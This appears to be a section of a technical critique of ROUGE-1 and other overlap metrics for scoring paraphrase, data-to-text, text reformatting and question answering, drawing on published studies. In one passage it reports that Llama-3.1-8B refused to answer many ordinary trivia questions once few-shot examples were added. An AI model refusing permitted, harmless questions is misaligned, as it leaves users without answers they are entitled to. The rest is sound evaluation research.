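Each input has one reference, and each candidate has a human score from 0 to 1. The researchers scored every candidate twice, once against the reference and once against the input. They call the second method "reference-free" because it needs no stored paraphrase. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human scores.

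| Measure | English, against reference | English, against input | Chinese, against reference | Chinese, against input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.12 | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| BERTScore | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

ROUGE-1 does slightly better than closely related metrics, but its correlation of 0.27 with the human scores means it accounts for only about 7% of their variation. iBLEU's penalty for copying did not help much. A version equivalent to *α* = 0.83 in Sun and Zhou's formula had correlations of 0.01 in English and 0.16 in Chinese.

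These correlations pool individual answers, so they do not show how well ROUGE-1 would rank whole systems. But ROUGE-1 would be consistently biased towards systems that reword less.

Most of the measures correlated better with human judgments when they compared candidates with the input instead of the reference. Shen and colleagues attribute this to overlap being more informative when the two texts are already similar. For English candidates closer to the reference than to the input, ROUGE-1's correlation was 0.37 against the reference and 0.27 against the input. For those closer to the input, it was 0.22 against the reference and 0.35 against the input. This second group made up 54% of the English candidates and 84% of the Chinese ones.

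Scoring against the input is flawed because a perfect copy gets full marks. The researchers acknowledge that their datasets may not give enough weight to rewording. When they added copies of some inputs as candidates with a human score of 0, the correlation for reference-free BERTScore fell from 0.49 to 0.32 in English. They did not report ROUGE-1 results for this version.

They also tested the two requirements of a good paraphrase separately by comparing pairs of candidates for the same input, again scoring each candidate against the input. When two candidates had reworded the input about equally but differed in meaning, the difference in ROUGE-1 correlated at 0.57 with the difference in human scores in English. When the two were similar in meaning but differed in rewording, and at least one was close to the input, the correlation was −0.39. ROUGE-1 therefore reflects some loss of meaning,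 but it also falls with the rewording that people want. People gave no extra credit for rewording beyond a certain point.

Shen and colleagues built a new measure, ParaScore, on these findings. It takes the candidate's BERTScore against the input or the reference, whichever is higher, and adds a bonus for rewording that stops growing once the candidate is different enough. Its correlations were 0.52 in English and 0.49 in Chinese, higher than those of the other measures but still modest.

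### Tests on newer models

Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, tested measures on rewrites by nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models rewrote texts in ten languages to match the style of a sample, and three people rated each rewrite. The study included edit distance and other simple character comparisons, but not ROUGE. To score factual accuracy, these measures compared the rewrite with the original text, much as Shen and colleagues' reference-free scoring does.

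Edit distance had a rank correlation of 0.41 with people's ratings of factual errors, not far below the correlations for GPT-5.5 (0.45) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.48) as judges. The correlations with people's ratings of style were much lower, at 0.06 for edit distance, 0.07 for GPT-5.5 and 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Jangra and de Wynter then trained a statistical model to predict the human ratings from each measure's scores, separately for each language and type of rating. After this calibration, simple measures were competitive with the best judges on factual accuracy and better than them on style. This partly supports comparing a rewrite with its source, but the calibration requires human ratings, and a raw ROUGE-1 score against a stored reference has not been calibrated in this way.

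Lemesle and colleagues got less encouraging results when they used automatic metrics to choose between two revisions of a paragraph from a scientific paper. They measured each metric's agreement with people's preferences using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was −0.03 for BLEU, 0.00 for METEOR and 0.01 for edit distance. Their best method, which uses a language model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no", reached 0.34.

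Overlap scores are still common in the field. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Vietnamese Sentence Paraphrases* (2025), one model leads on BLEU and ROUGE-2 while another has a higher BERTScore, so the choice of measure affects which model looks best.

### How far more references help

Defenders of overlap scores can reply that the problem is having only one reference. *SMCLM* (2025), which uses ROUGE-L to evaluate paraphrases, notes that such scores depend heavily on the number of references. In Mao and Lee's Quora data, 64% of the sentences had only one reference. Mao and Lee recommended using BLEU and similar measures only on sentences with several references.

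More references help, but with diminishing returns. For example, a five-word sentence in which each word has three equally good options has 3⁵ = 243 valid wordings. If the model and the people who write the references all choose at random, a correct answer has an average ROUGE-1 of 0.33 with one reference. Using the score from the best-matching reference raises this average to 0.55 with four references, 0.66 with ten and 0.87 with a hundred. Real sentences are usually longer and can change in structure, so they have far more valid wordings.

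Extra references can also raise a copying model's score. Mao and Lee found that scores for copying generally rose at first as references were added, then showed no clear trend.

Chang and colleagues' experiments with BLEU showed that language models can now write extra references cheaply. But "Flights from Florida to New York" would still score 1.0 no matter how many correct paraphrases a researcher added.

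## Text written from data and text reformatting

In a data-to-text task, a model receives structured facts and writes sentences that express them. As with paraphrase, many wordings are correct, but the sentences must also match the facts, and ROUGE-1 compares them only with the reference. In a reformatting task, such as adding missing punctuation, the model should keep the words and change what comes between them, which ROUGE-1 does not count.

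### An error and a change of style cost the same

WebNLG, the data-to-text dataset in FedDPA's first benchmark, gives a model one to five facts at a time, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) quote the fact "John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio" in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*. A reference for it might be "San Antonio was the birthplace of John E Blaha".

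| Answer | Correct? | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio is the birthplace of John E Blaha | Yes | 8 | 0.89 |
| San Diego was the birthplace of John E Blaha | No | 8 | 0.89 |
| John E Blaha was born in San Antonio | Yes | 6 | 0.71 |

The first two answers each differ from the reference by one word. When the answer and the reference both have *n* words, that difference lowers the score by 1/*n*, whether the word is a harmless variant or the wrong city. The third answer is also correct, but it scores lower than the wrong one because its sentence is structured differently.

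In items with several facts, some errors do not lower the ROUGE-1 score. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so an answer that swaps two people's birthplaces can still score 1.0.

In Yang and colleagues' results, the six methods scored between 71.25 and 73.71 on WebNLG. For a 20-word description, that gap of about 2.5 points is about half a word. A reader can't tell from the scores whether the difference was in the facts or the style.

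Style can account for much larger differences. Before researchers trained the first base model on the Flan collection, it scored 13.9 on WebNLG with no examples in its prompt and 68.3 with three. The prompt contained the facts both times, so most of the gain probably came from seeing what an answer should look like.

### References that go beyond the data

Unlike the references discussed so far, those in automatically built datasets often don't contain exactly what the data contain. WikiBio, for example, pairs the fact table from a Wikipedia biography with the article's opening sentence, which may mention facts that aren't in the table. Dhingra and colleagues call a reference divergent if it includes information that the table doesn't support.

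One example in the paper is the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The table gives his dates of birth and death, his birthplace (Seattle, Washington) and his occupation, but not his band. The reference gives his name and dates and describes him as a drummer "in the Seattle band Silkworm". Three possible answers differ only after the word "drummer". The ROUGE-1 column below is based on the standard tokeniser, and the other scores are from the paper, which does not name its ROUGE variant.

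| After "drummer" | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE in the paper | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" (false) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Nothing | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" (true, and in the table) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

ROUGE-1 reverses the correct ranking of the three answers. The false answer gains points for matching "in", "the" and "band", while the most informative one loses points for "from" and "Washington". Only PARENT, the measure the researchers propose, ranks them correctly.

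A faithful model can't avoid this loss. If 5 of the 20 words in a reference have no support in the data, an answer containing only the other 15 scores 0.86.

References in WikiBio often diverge from their tables. Three crowdworkers checked each reference in a sample, and by majority vote 62% contained information that was not in the table, although the workers' agreement was only fair. In a separate comparison, people preferred the best system's descriptions to the references. A model that scored 1.0 on every item would therefore reproduce texts that people liked less than that system's.

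### How PARENT uses the data

PARENT stands for "Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table". An n-gram is a sequence of *n* adjacent words, and PARENT uses sequences of one to four. The calculation has five steps:

1. **Support from the data.** Each sequence *g* gets a weight *w*(*g*) between 0 and 1. In the simpler version, this is the share of its words that appear anywhere in the table. Another version uses training examples to estimate how likely each word is, given the words in the table.
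2. **Precision.** A sequence in the answer earns 1 if it also appears in the reference, and *w*(*g*) if it doesn't. The program averages these credits for each sequence length, then takes the geometric mean of the four averages.
3. **Recall against the reference.** This is the share of the reference's sequences that the answer also has, with each sequence counted in proportion to *w*(*g*). "Silkworm" is not in the table, so its weight is 0 and leaving it out costs nothing. The program again takes the geometric mean over the four lengths.
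4. **Recall against the data.** For each entry in the table, the program finds the longest series of its words that the answer contains in the same order, and divides by the entry's length. It then averages over the entries.
5. **Combination.** Overall recall is (recall against the reference)^(1−*λ*) × (recall against the data)^*λ*, where *λ* is between 0 and 1. PARENT is the harmonic mean of precision and overall recall.

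Researchers who have human ratings can choose the *λ* that best fits those ratings. Otherwise, they can set 1 − *λ* to the share of the data that the reference covers, which gave an average *λ* of 0.6 on WikiBio. Because step 5 multiplies the two recalls, both must be high for a high score. A system that lists the table's values without forming sentences gets a low score.

The Dahlquist answers show the effect on single words. The answer ending "from Seattle, Washington" has 14 words, 12 of them in the reference. PARENT also counts "Washington", which is in the table, so precision rises from 0.86 to 0.93. The false answer stays at 0.82 because "California", "Grateful" and "Dead" are in neither the reference nor the table. The true answer also contains all five words of the table's "Born" entry, while the other two answers contain only three.

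PARENT has weaknesses too. The simpler version of *w*(*g*) does not check which fact a word belongs to. Dahlquist was born in Seattle and died in Skokie, but "died in Seattle" earns the same weight as "born in Seattle", because the table contains "Died", "Born" and "Seattle". PARENT also gives full credit for any match with the reference. Dhingra and colleagues defend this by arguing that a system is very unlikely to write "Silkworm" if the table doesn't mention it. That was reasonable in 2019, but a current language model may produce the band's name from its training text.

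Later researchers adapted the measure to other tasks. In *ToTTo* (2020), the data include highlighted table cells, and recall against the data counts only those cells. Otherwise a model could raise its score by mentioning parts of the table irrelevant to the request.

### Agreement with human ratings of PARENT, ROUGE and BLEU

Dhingra and colleagues tested the measures on 1,100 WikiBio tables. About 500 crowdworkers made 8,800 comparisons between pairs of descriptions, judging how natural, faithful and informative they were. The researchers turned these choices into one human score per system. They then computed Pearson's correlation between the human scores and each automatic measure, first for four different types of system and then for 13 versions of the best type with different settings.

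| Measure | Four types of system | 13 versions of one system |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 |
| PARENT, co-occurrence version | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| PARENT, word-overlap version | 0.912 | 0.763 |

Among the 13 similar versions, higher ROUGE scores tended to go with worse human ratings, so a researcher who used ROUGE to choose the settings would probably have picked a poor version. This matters for federated fine-tuning, where researchers usually compare methods that share a base model and produce similar text.

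PARENT's advantage came from using the table. The average of the word-overlap version's two correlations fell from 0.838 to 0.168 without the weights *w*(*g*), and to 0.328 without recall against the data. But PARENT was poor at judging individual answers. Its better version agreed with people on 60.6% of pairs, compared with 55.6% for BLEU and 50% for guessing.

The results were different on WebNLG, where people wrote the references to express the facts. Across nine systems and 223 items, BLEU's average correlation with ratings of grammar, fluency and meaning was 0.815, not far below the 0.846 of PARENT's co-occurrence version. The gap was larger for meaning alone, at 0.775 and 0.877. (The paper's ROUGE and METEOR figures for WebNLG are all identical, so one set may be a copying error.) Divergent references are therefore a much weaker objection to FedDPA's data-to-text scores than they would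 be on WikiBio, but ROUGE-1 still penalizes errors and style changes equally.

### Better at finding bad answers than ranking good ones

System averages can look reliable even when scores for single answers are not. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) found this for data-to-text by comparing 21 automatic measures with human ratings of 2,460 outputs from three systems, RNNLG, TGen and LOLS. The systems wrote replies for an automated assistant from data such as a restaurant's name, area and price range. The three datasets covered Cambridge restaurants, San Francisco restaurants and San Francisco hotels. Three crowdworkers rated each output from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality.

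On each of the three datasets, the system with more word overlap also had the higher average informativeness. This is encouraging, but the evidence is only three comparisons, because each dataset had only two systems.

The item-level correlations were weak. In each of the six combinations of system and dataset, the best word-based measure had a rank correlation with informativeness between 0.09 and 0.30. ROUGE, again of an unnamed variant, was the best word-based measure in one of them, at 0.20. For TGen's Cambridge outputs, the number of words per sentence had a correlation of 0.33, higher than that of any word-based measure.

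The word-based measures agreed better with human ratings on bad outputs. Their correlations were 0.3 to 0.5 among outputs that people rated 1 or 2 for informativeness, but the highest barely reached 0.2 among average and good outputs. This helps explain the weak overall results, since 79% of outputs were rated high for informativeness and at most 7% were rated low. Current language models rarely write the garbled sentences that these measures detected, so most comparisons between models probably involve average or good outputs, where overlap is least useful.

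Even a garbled sentence can beat a good one, as two of the paper's examples show when scored with ROUGE-1:

- LOLS wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", and people gave it the top rating of 6. Against the reference "the donatello has internet", it scores 0.40.
- TGen wrote a sentence that began "x is a restaurant on the riverside called located at the riverside" and ended in mid-phrase. It also left out the type of food and the price. People gave it a 1, but its ROUGE-1 is 0.56.

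More references did not clearly make the measures more reliable. They were most reliable on the Cambridge data, which had two references per item, while the San Francisco sets averaged more than five. Novikova and colleagues suggest that with many references, almost any answer will match one of them. Some references also contained mistakes, such as "childs" for "children", and a system that learned the mistake would score higher for repeating it.

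These systems are much weaker than today's models, so the exact correlations may no longer hold. But ROUGE-L also matched faithfulness ratings poorly in MobQA, the 2025 test on records of people's movements, so the problem is not limited to old systems.

### Restoring punctuation

FedDPA's first benchmark also includes the Flan task fix_punct, in which the model restores punctuation that was deleted from ordinary sentences, many of them from websites. The request has ten wordings, including "Add punctuation" and "Please fix the punctuation". The input keeps its capital letters, and the reference is the original sentence.

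When a model has to restore punctuation and capitals, ROUGE-1 misses most of the changes because the standard tokeniser replaces punctuation with spaces and ignores capitals. An unchanged copy of the input usually scores 1.0, except where removing the punctuation had joined words together.

| Input, copied as the answer | Reference | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| She then heard the same voice again a little louder | She then heard the same voice again, a little louder. | 1.00 |
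| Lets go back in time to late eighties | Let's go back in time to late eighties | 0.82 |
| 15th EURussia summit held in Moscow Russia | 15th EU-Russia summit held in Moscow, Russia. | 0.80 |

The tokeniser splits "Let's" into "let" and "s", neither of which matches "lets". The task also deletes accented letters, which causes a similar problem. "Mémoire" becomes "Mmoire" in the input, while the tokeniser splits "Mémoire" in the reference into "m" and "moire".

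In a small sample of 26 items from the task, an unchanged copy of the input scores 100 out of 100 on 20 items and averages 97.1, with a standard error of about 1.3. Yang and colleagues report scores between 96.32 and 97.36 for their six methods. If they used the standard tokeniser, copying every sentence unchanged would probably have scored about as well as any of those methods.

A model could restore every comma and full stop correctly and still get the same score as a copy of the input. With this tokeniser, copying would score only about three points below a perfect answer, and that gap would depend mainly on apostrophes, hyphens, decimal points and accented letters. The one-point spread between the methods would therefore be almost no evidence of how well they punctuate.

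The paper names the metric only as "ROGUE-1" and gives no package or settings, so the tokeniser is uncertain and interpreting these scores requires checking FedDPA's released code. If the code splits text only at spaces, "again," and "again" count as different words. The same 26 copies would then average about 0.84, and a score of 96 or 97 would show real success. The standard tokeniser seems more likely, because some references contain stray symbols, such as an "@" at the start, that a model could hardly predict.

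ROUGE-1 can take punctuation into account if researchers supply a tokeniser that keeps it, and MMEval, OpenMMLab's evaluation library, can also turn off lowercasing. A more direct test would compute precision and recall on the punctuation marks alone. The 2026 benchmarks of Xiang and colleagues still use ROUGE-1 to score a punctuation task.

### Restoring spaces

The second FedDPA benchmark has a different reformatting task, word_segment, where the input is a sentence without spaces, such as "Thewaiterisstandinginthedoorwayasweleave." The tokeniser treats this as a single word, which matches none of the ten words in the reference, so an answer that copies the input scores 0.

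Punctuation sometimes separates a word by chance in text that has no spaces. In "1709Mfr.oftextiles,wearingapparel,leather", the last comma isolates "leather", so copying the input unchanged scores 0.18. Copying averages about 0.11 across a sample of 19 items where the task is to add spaces.

ROUGE-1 suits this task much better. If a model misses one space in a ten-word sentence, two of the reference words go unmatched, and the answer scores 16/19, or about 84 out of 100. Yang and colleagues' methods scored between 89.52 and 91.81, far above what copying the input would score, so the models had learned to separate words.

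Two of the ten wordings in the Flan collection reverse the task and ask the model to remove the spaces. The reference is then often a single long string. An answer that leaves in one space becomes two words that match nothing, so it scores 0 instead of 1.0.

The results tables call both the punctuation task and the spaces task "Text Formatting". With the standard tokeniser, returning the input unchanged would score about 97 on punctuation and 11 on spaces. The best scores were 97.36 for punctuation and 91.81 for spaces, so the higher punctuation score doesn't show that the models were better at that task.

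## Free-form answers to questions

When a model answers a question in its own words, the part that matters may be one name or date in a longer sentence. The reference answer is often just that name or date, so the other words in a correct answer can make its ROUGE-1 score very low. The problem is worst when researchers use a fixed cut-off score to mark answers right or wrong.

### The 0.3 cut-off

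Such cut-offs are common in research on hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. A hallucination detector estimates how likely an answer is to be false without seeing a reference. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false. Many decide this with ROUGE-L, counting an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3 against the reference and as a hallucination otherwise. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) traces the rule to *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023).

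If a one-word reference appears in an answer of *n* words, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 2/(*n* + 1). This is 0.33 for a five-word answer and 0.29 for a six-word answer, so the rule rejects every correct answer of six words or more. An answer that contains the whole reference in order passes only if it is less than about 5.7 times as long as the reference, which means at most 11 words for a two-word reference and 16 for a three-word one.

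Wrong answers can also pass the cut-off. The examples below come from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a critical study of this practice. In each, ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1.

| Question | Reference | Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | Verdict at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | Yes | 0.15 | Wrong |
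| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | Yes | 0.00 | Wrong |
| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes. | No | 0.50 | Right |

Errors like the one in the first row were the most common.

McCabe and colleagues point out that the best cut-off depends on how brief the references are and how wordy the model is, so no single value can be right for every experiment. They used a language-model judge instead. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) reports results for cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, with both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. The two variants mostly gave very similar results, so evidence about ROUGE-L in this kind of research is a good guide to ROUGE-1.

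### How ROUGE-L and a judge compare with people

*The Illusion of Progress* tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on about 11,600 questions from three datasets. NQ-Open contains real Google searches, TriviaQA contains trivia, and SQuAD has longer and more complex questions. Both models were told to answer "as briefly as possible". Every answer was then labelled twice, once with ROUGE-L at the 0.3 cut-off and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

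Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions to find out which labels were better. In the table, precision is the share of a method's rejected answers that people also considered wrong. Recall is the share of the answers people considered wrong that the method rejected. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
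| ROUGE-L at 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |

All eight figures are consistent with a sample of 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones. ROUGE-L and the judge each rejected 67 of the 70 wrong answers, but ROUGE-L also rejected 100 of the 130 right answers, compared with 24 for the judge.

(The paper contradicts itself about these results. The abstract correctly gives ROUGE high recall and very low precision, but a passage in the main text credits it with high precision and a failure to detect many hallucinations.)

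These error rates don't apply to answers in general, because the researchers took disagreements between ROUGE-L and the judge into account when choosing the 200 answers. The judge accepted 54.5% of the answers in the sample, compared with 36% to 39% of Mistral's answers on the full dataset. Both methods rejected at least 64 of the same wrong answers, although an appendix implies that they disagreed on every answer in the sample. The study is good evidence that the judge is usually right when the two methods disagree, but it doesn't show how often they disagree.

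### A different winner

The labels for the full datasets show more clearly how much the choice matters. The next table shows the percentage of answers that each method counted as correct. The researchers ran each test twice, once with only the question in the prompt and once with five examples of short answers before it.

| Dataset | Examples in prompt | Llama, ROUGE-L | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, judge |
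|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0 | 24.2 | 7.8 | 43.2 | 39.0 |
| NQ-Open | 5 | 28.1 | 20.9 | 29.2 | 35.8 |
| SQuAD | 0 | 20.2 | 5.8 | 25.0 | 25.3 |
| SQuAD | 5 | 22.0 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 58.8 | 29.0 | 71.1 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA | 5 | 63.7 | 53.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 |

Llama scores higher than Mistral on ROUGE-L in all six rows, but the judge rates Mistral higher in four of them, two of them by only 0.3 points. On NQ-Open without examples, Llama appears three times as accurate as Mistral under ROUGE-L, while the judge's scores for the two models differ by about four points.

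On NQ-Open, adding the examples raised Mistral's ROUGE-L accuracy from 7.8% to 20.9%, but its accuracy according to the judge fell slightly. The examples evidently taught it to write shorter answers without making them more accurate. Llama's ROUGE-L accuracy also rose, while its accuracy according to the judge fell by 14 points. Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 questions with the examples and 139 without them. That increase is about 15% of the questions, enough to explain the whole fall.

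This is the same problem as with extra words around a label.

### Answer length as a hallucination detector

*The Illusion of Progress* is mainly about how these labelling errors distort tests of hallucination detectors. One such detector uses semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The model answers the same question several times, and the detector groups the answers by meaning and scores how spread out they are across the groups. A high score suggests that the model is guessing. In the simplest version, the score is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the groups, where *p* is the share of answers in a group. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and an even split between two meanings scores 0.69.

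The study measures detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows averages over the three datasets when the prompt contains no examples. Perplexity reflects how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, while Eigenscore and eRank are based on the model's internal activity. The detector in the answer length row uses only the length of the answer.

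| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length is the best detector for both models, which is unsurprising because the labels depend heavily on length. Eigenscore and eRank also benefit because they correlate strongly with length (0.76 to 0.89). With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is best for both models, so a researcher who relied on ROUGE-L would have chosen the wrong detector.

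The paper's most prominent figure, a drop of up to 45.9% in a detector's performance, is for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, where AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's. The difference of 0.268 is 45.9% of the lower figure, but a drop is normally expressed as a share of the higher one, which would make it 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because a detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084.

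The researchers also tested the effect of length directly by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. Repetition lowers ROUGE-L because the added words have nothing left to match in the reference. For example, a correct five-word answer to a question with a one-word reference scores 0.33. Written twice, it scores 0.18 and is labelled a hallucination. On NQ-Open, AUROC rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.935 with one and 0.964 with four, so the detector seemed to improve although the answers contained the same information.

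Length gives some information about correctness, since the answers the judge marked wrong tended to be longer than those it marked right. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of several answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy's 0.773 and 0.732.

The examples also brought the two sets of labels closer together. For Llama, the gap between eRank's two AUROC values shrank from 0.127 to 0.029. For Mistral, Eigenscore's gap shrank from 0.161 to 0.066. The researchers attribute this to the answers matching the references' format more closely.

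ROUGE did better when the researchers compared several text measures with the judge's labels without relying on a single cut-off. Its AUROC was 0.878 for Llama's answers and 0.825 for Mistral's, higher than BERTScore, BLEU and two measures designed to check factual consistency. With examples in the prompt, these figures rose to 0.921 and 0.878. A correct answer therefore usually scored higher than a wrong answer from the same model. Much of ROUGE's error came from applying the same 0.3 cut-off to models that write answers of different lengths.

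### Questions with names for answers

Overlap scores can work well when the answers are short and contain many names. For *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025), native speakers wrote questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine that many local people could answer but few outsiders could. For example, the reference answer to a question about the name of a singer in a photograph is "Karel Kryl". Most references are short noun phrases, averaging about 20 characters in Czech and Slovak and just over 30 in Ukrainian.

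Two people independently judged whether each model's answers were correct. The researchers compared these judgements with several automatic measures, including chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters instead of whole words. The table gives the correlations, and the system-level figures are rank correlations averaged over the countries and languages.

| Measure | Text questions, system level | Text questions, item level | Photo questions, system level | Photo questions, item level |
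|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.833 | 0.477 | 0.761 | 0.370 |
| chrF | 0.867 | 0.594 | 0.550 | 0.409 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B as judge | 0.950 | 0.790 | 1.000 | 0.807 |

The paper reports in its text that BLEU, chrF and ROUGE-L all have system-level correlations above 0.85 on text questions. But in its table, only chrF is above 0.85 for correctness, and BLEU's correlation is 0.733. ROUGE-L reaches 0.883 under a stricter standard, which also requires that everything in the answer be true and that it contain only what the question asked for. This makes sense because ROUGE-L penalises extra words.

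Libovický and colleagues suggest that overlap works well here because so many answers contain names. A name has few alternative forms, so a correct answer will probably use the same words as the reference. ChrF may have done better than ROUGE-L on text questions because names in Slavic languages change their endings with grammar. ROUGE-L treats a word with a different ending as a complete mismatch, while chrF still counts the characters that match.

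The system-level results come from only a few models, and one of them was far better than the rest on text questions. With five models, swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.9, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.8. ROUGE-L's average of 0.833 is therefore good but not perfect, even for models that were fairly easy to tell apart. Its item-level correlation of 0.477 means it explains less than a quarter of the variation in people's verdicts, while the judge explains over 60%.

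### Questions without one right answer

Some questions ask for an opinion or a personal choice, so two good answers may have nothing in common. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses questions like this from the forum AskReddit, such as what the least stressful job is. Five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered 11,528 questions. The researchers compared each answer with every direct reply people had posted to the question and kept the highest ROUGE-1 score. Half of the questions had 14 or more replies.

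The random baselines come from scoring each answer against the replies to a different question. All scores in the table are out of 100, and the random baselines are rounded to whole points.

| Model | Average words | ROUGE-1, best-matching reply | Random baseline | ROUGE-1, average over replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 25.09 | 15 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 23.73 | 13 | 6.5 |
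| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 23.38 | 17 | 8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 23.28 | 16 | 8.3 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 22.18 | 16 | 8.1 |

The models' ROUGE-1 scores range from 22.18 to 25.09, and the average random baseline is 15.24. An answer to an unrelated question therefore gets more than 60% of a real answer's score. ROUGE-L results are similar, with scores from 16.72 to 21.78 and a baseline of 12.27. On average, both measures give real answers higher scores than answers to unrelated questions.

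ROUGE-1 scores are much less useful for deciding which model is best. The highest and lowest scores differ by 2.91 points, while the models' random baselines differ by up to about 4. Longer answers have higher baselines because they contain more common words that happen to match. Subtracting each model's baseline puts Qwen and Falcon about level at the top, well ahead of the other three. Averaging over all the replies instead of taking the best match puts the same two models at the bottom. Because the rankings change with the scoring method even when the answers are the same, they are not a sound basis for choosing a model.

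The models may have been about equally good. Three language-model judges easily distinguished real answers from random ones, but they too found little difference between the models. No two models differed by more than 0.16 standard deviations on how well their answers reflected the replies. The study has no human ratings of the answers, so it can't show whether ROUGE-1 missed a real difference in quality.

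BERTScore seemed better at separating the models only before the researchers adjusted for answer length. The largest difference between models in its precision scores was 0.63 standard deviations before the adjustment and 0.09 after it.

The choice of references also had a large effect. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, used a machine-written summary of the replies as the only reference. ROUGE-1 ranged from 9.13 for Gemma-2-9B to 19.97 for Mistral-7B, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. Only two of the four models were also in the later study, so the models account for some of the change in scores. But a summary of many opinions is also an odd standard for a single answer. When asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, Gemma named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The summary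 mentioned the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, among others, so this reasonable answer had a ROUGE-L of only 7.92.

### Long explanations

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) had found similar problems with long factual answers several years earlier, in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. They used ELI5, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with answers of a paragraph or more. They built a system that took first place on the public leaderboard, then compared it with two methods that don't try to answer the question. One gives a random answer from the training data, and the other repeats the question five times.

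The reported scores are ROUGE-L and an F1 score for single words, which is close to ROUGE-1. The text must have been processed differently for the two scores, since ROUGE-L is higher than F1 in one row, which could not happen if both used the same words. RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems that look up documents before they answer.

| Answer | Single-word F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer from the training data | 17.8 | 16.2 |
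| The question, repeated five times | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| RAG | 17.2 | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer | 26.7 | 21.2 |

Repeating the question scores higher on ROUGE-L than both earlier systems, and the new system scores higher than the human answers. But when people compared the new system's answers with the human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time. ROUGE-1 gets both rankings right, with the repeated question below the earlier systems and the human answers 1.1 points above the new system. That small lead doesn't reflect how strongly people preferred the human answers, and ROUGE-1 still scores a random answer higher than RAG.

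Longer free-form answers tended to score higher, whereas extra length lowers the score when the reference is one word. The new system's answers averaged 187 words, and cutting them short lowered their ROUGE-L. A short answer can't match much of a long reference paragraph, while a longer answer picks up matches from common words.

ELI5 is a particularly hard test for overlap metrics. Its questions have about 12 human answers each, but people could read earlier answers before writing their own and may have tried to add something different. Human grading was also difficult. The graders were mostly computer science graduate students, often unfamiliar with the topic, and they took about two minutes to compare each pair of answers.

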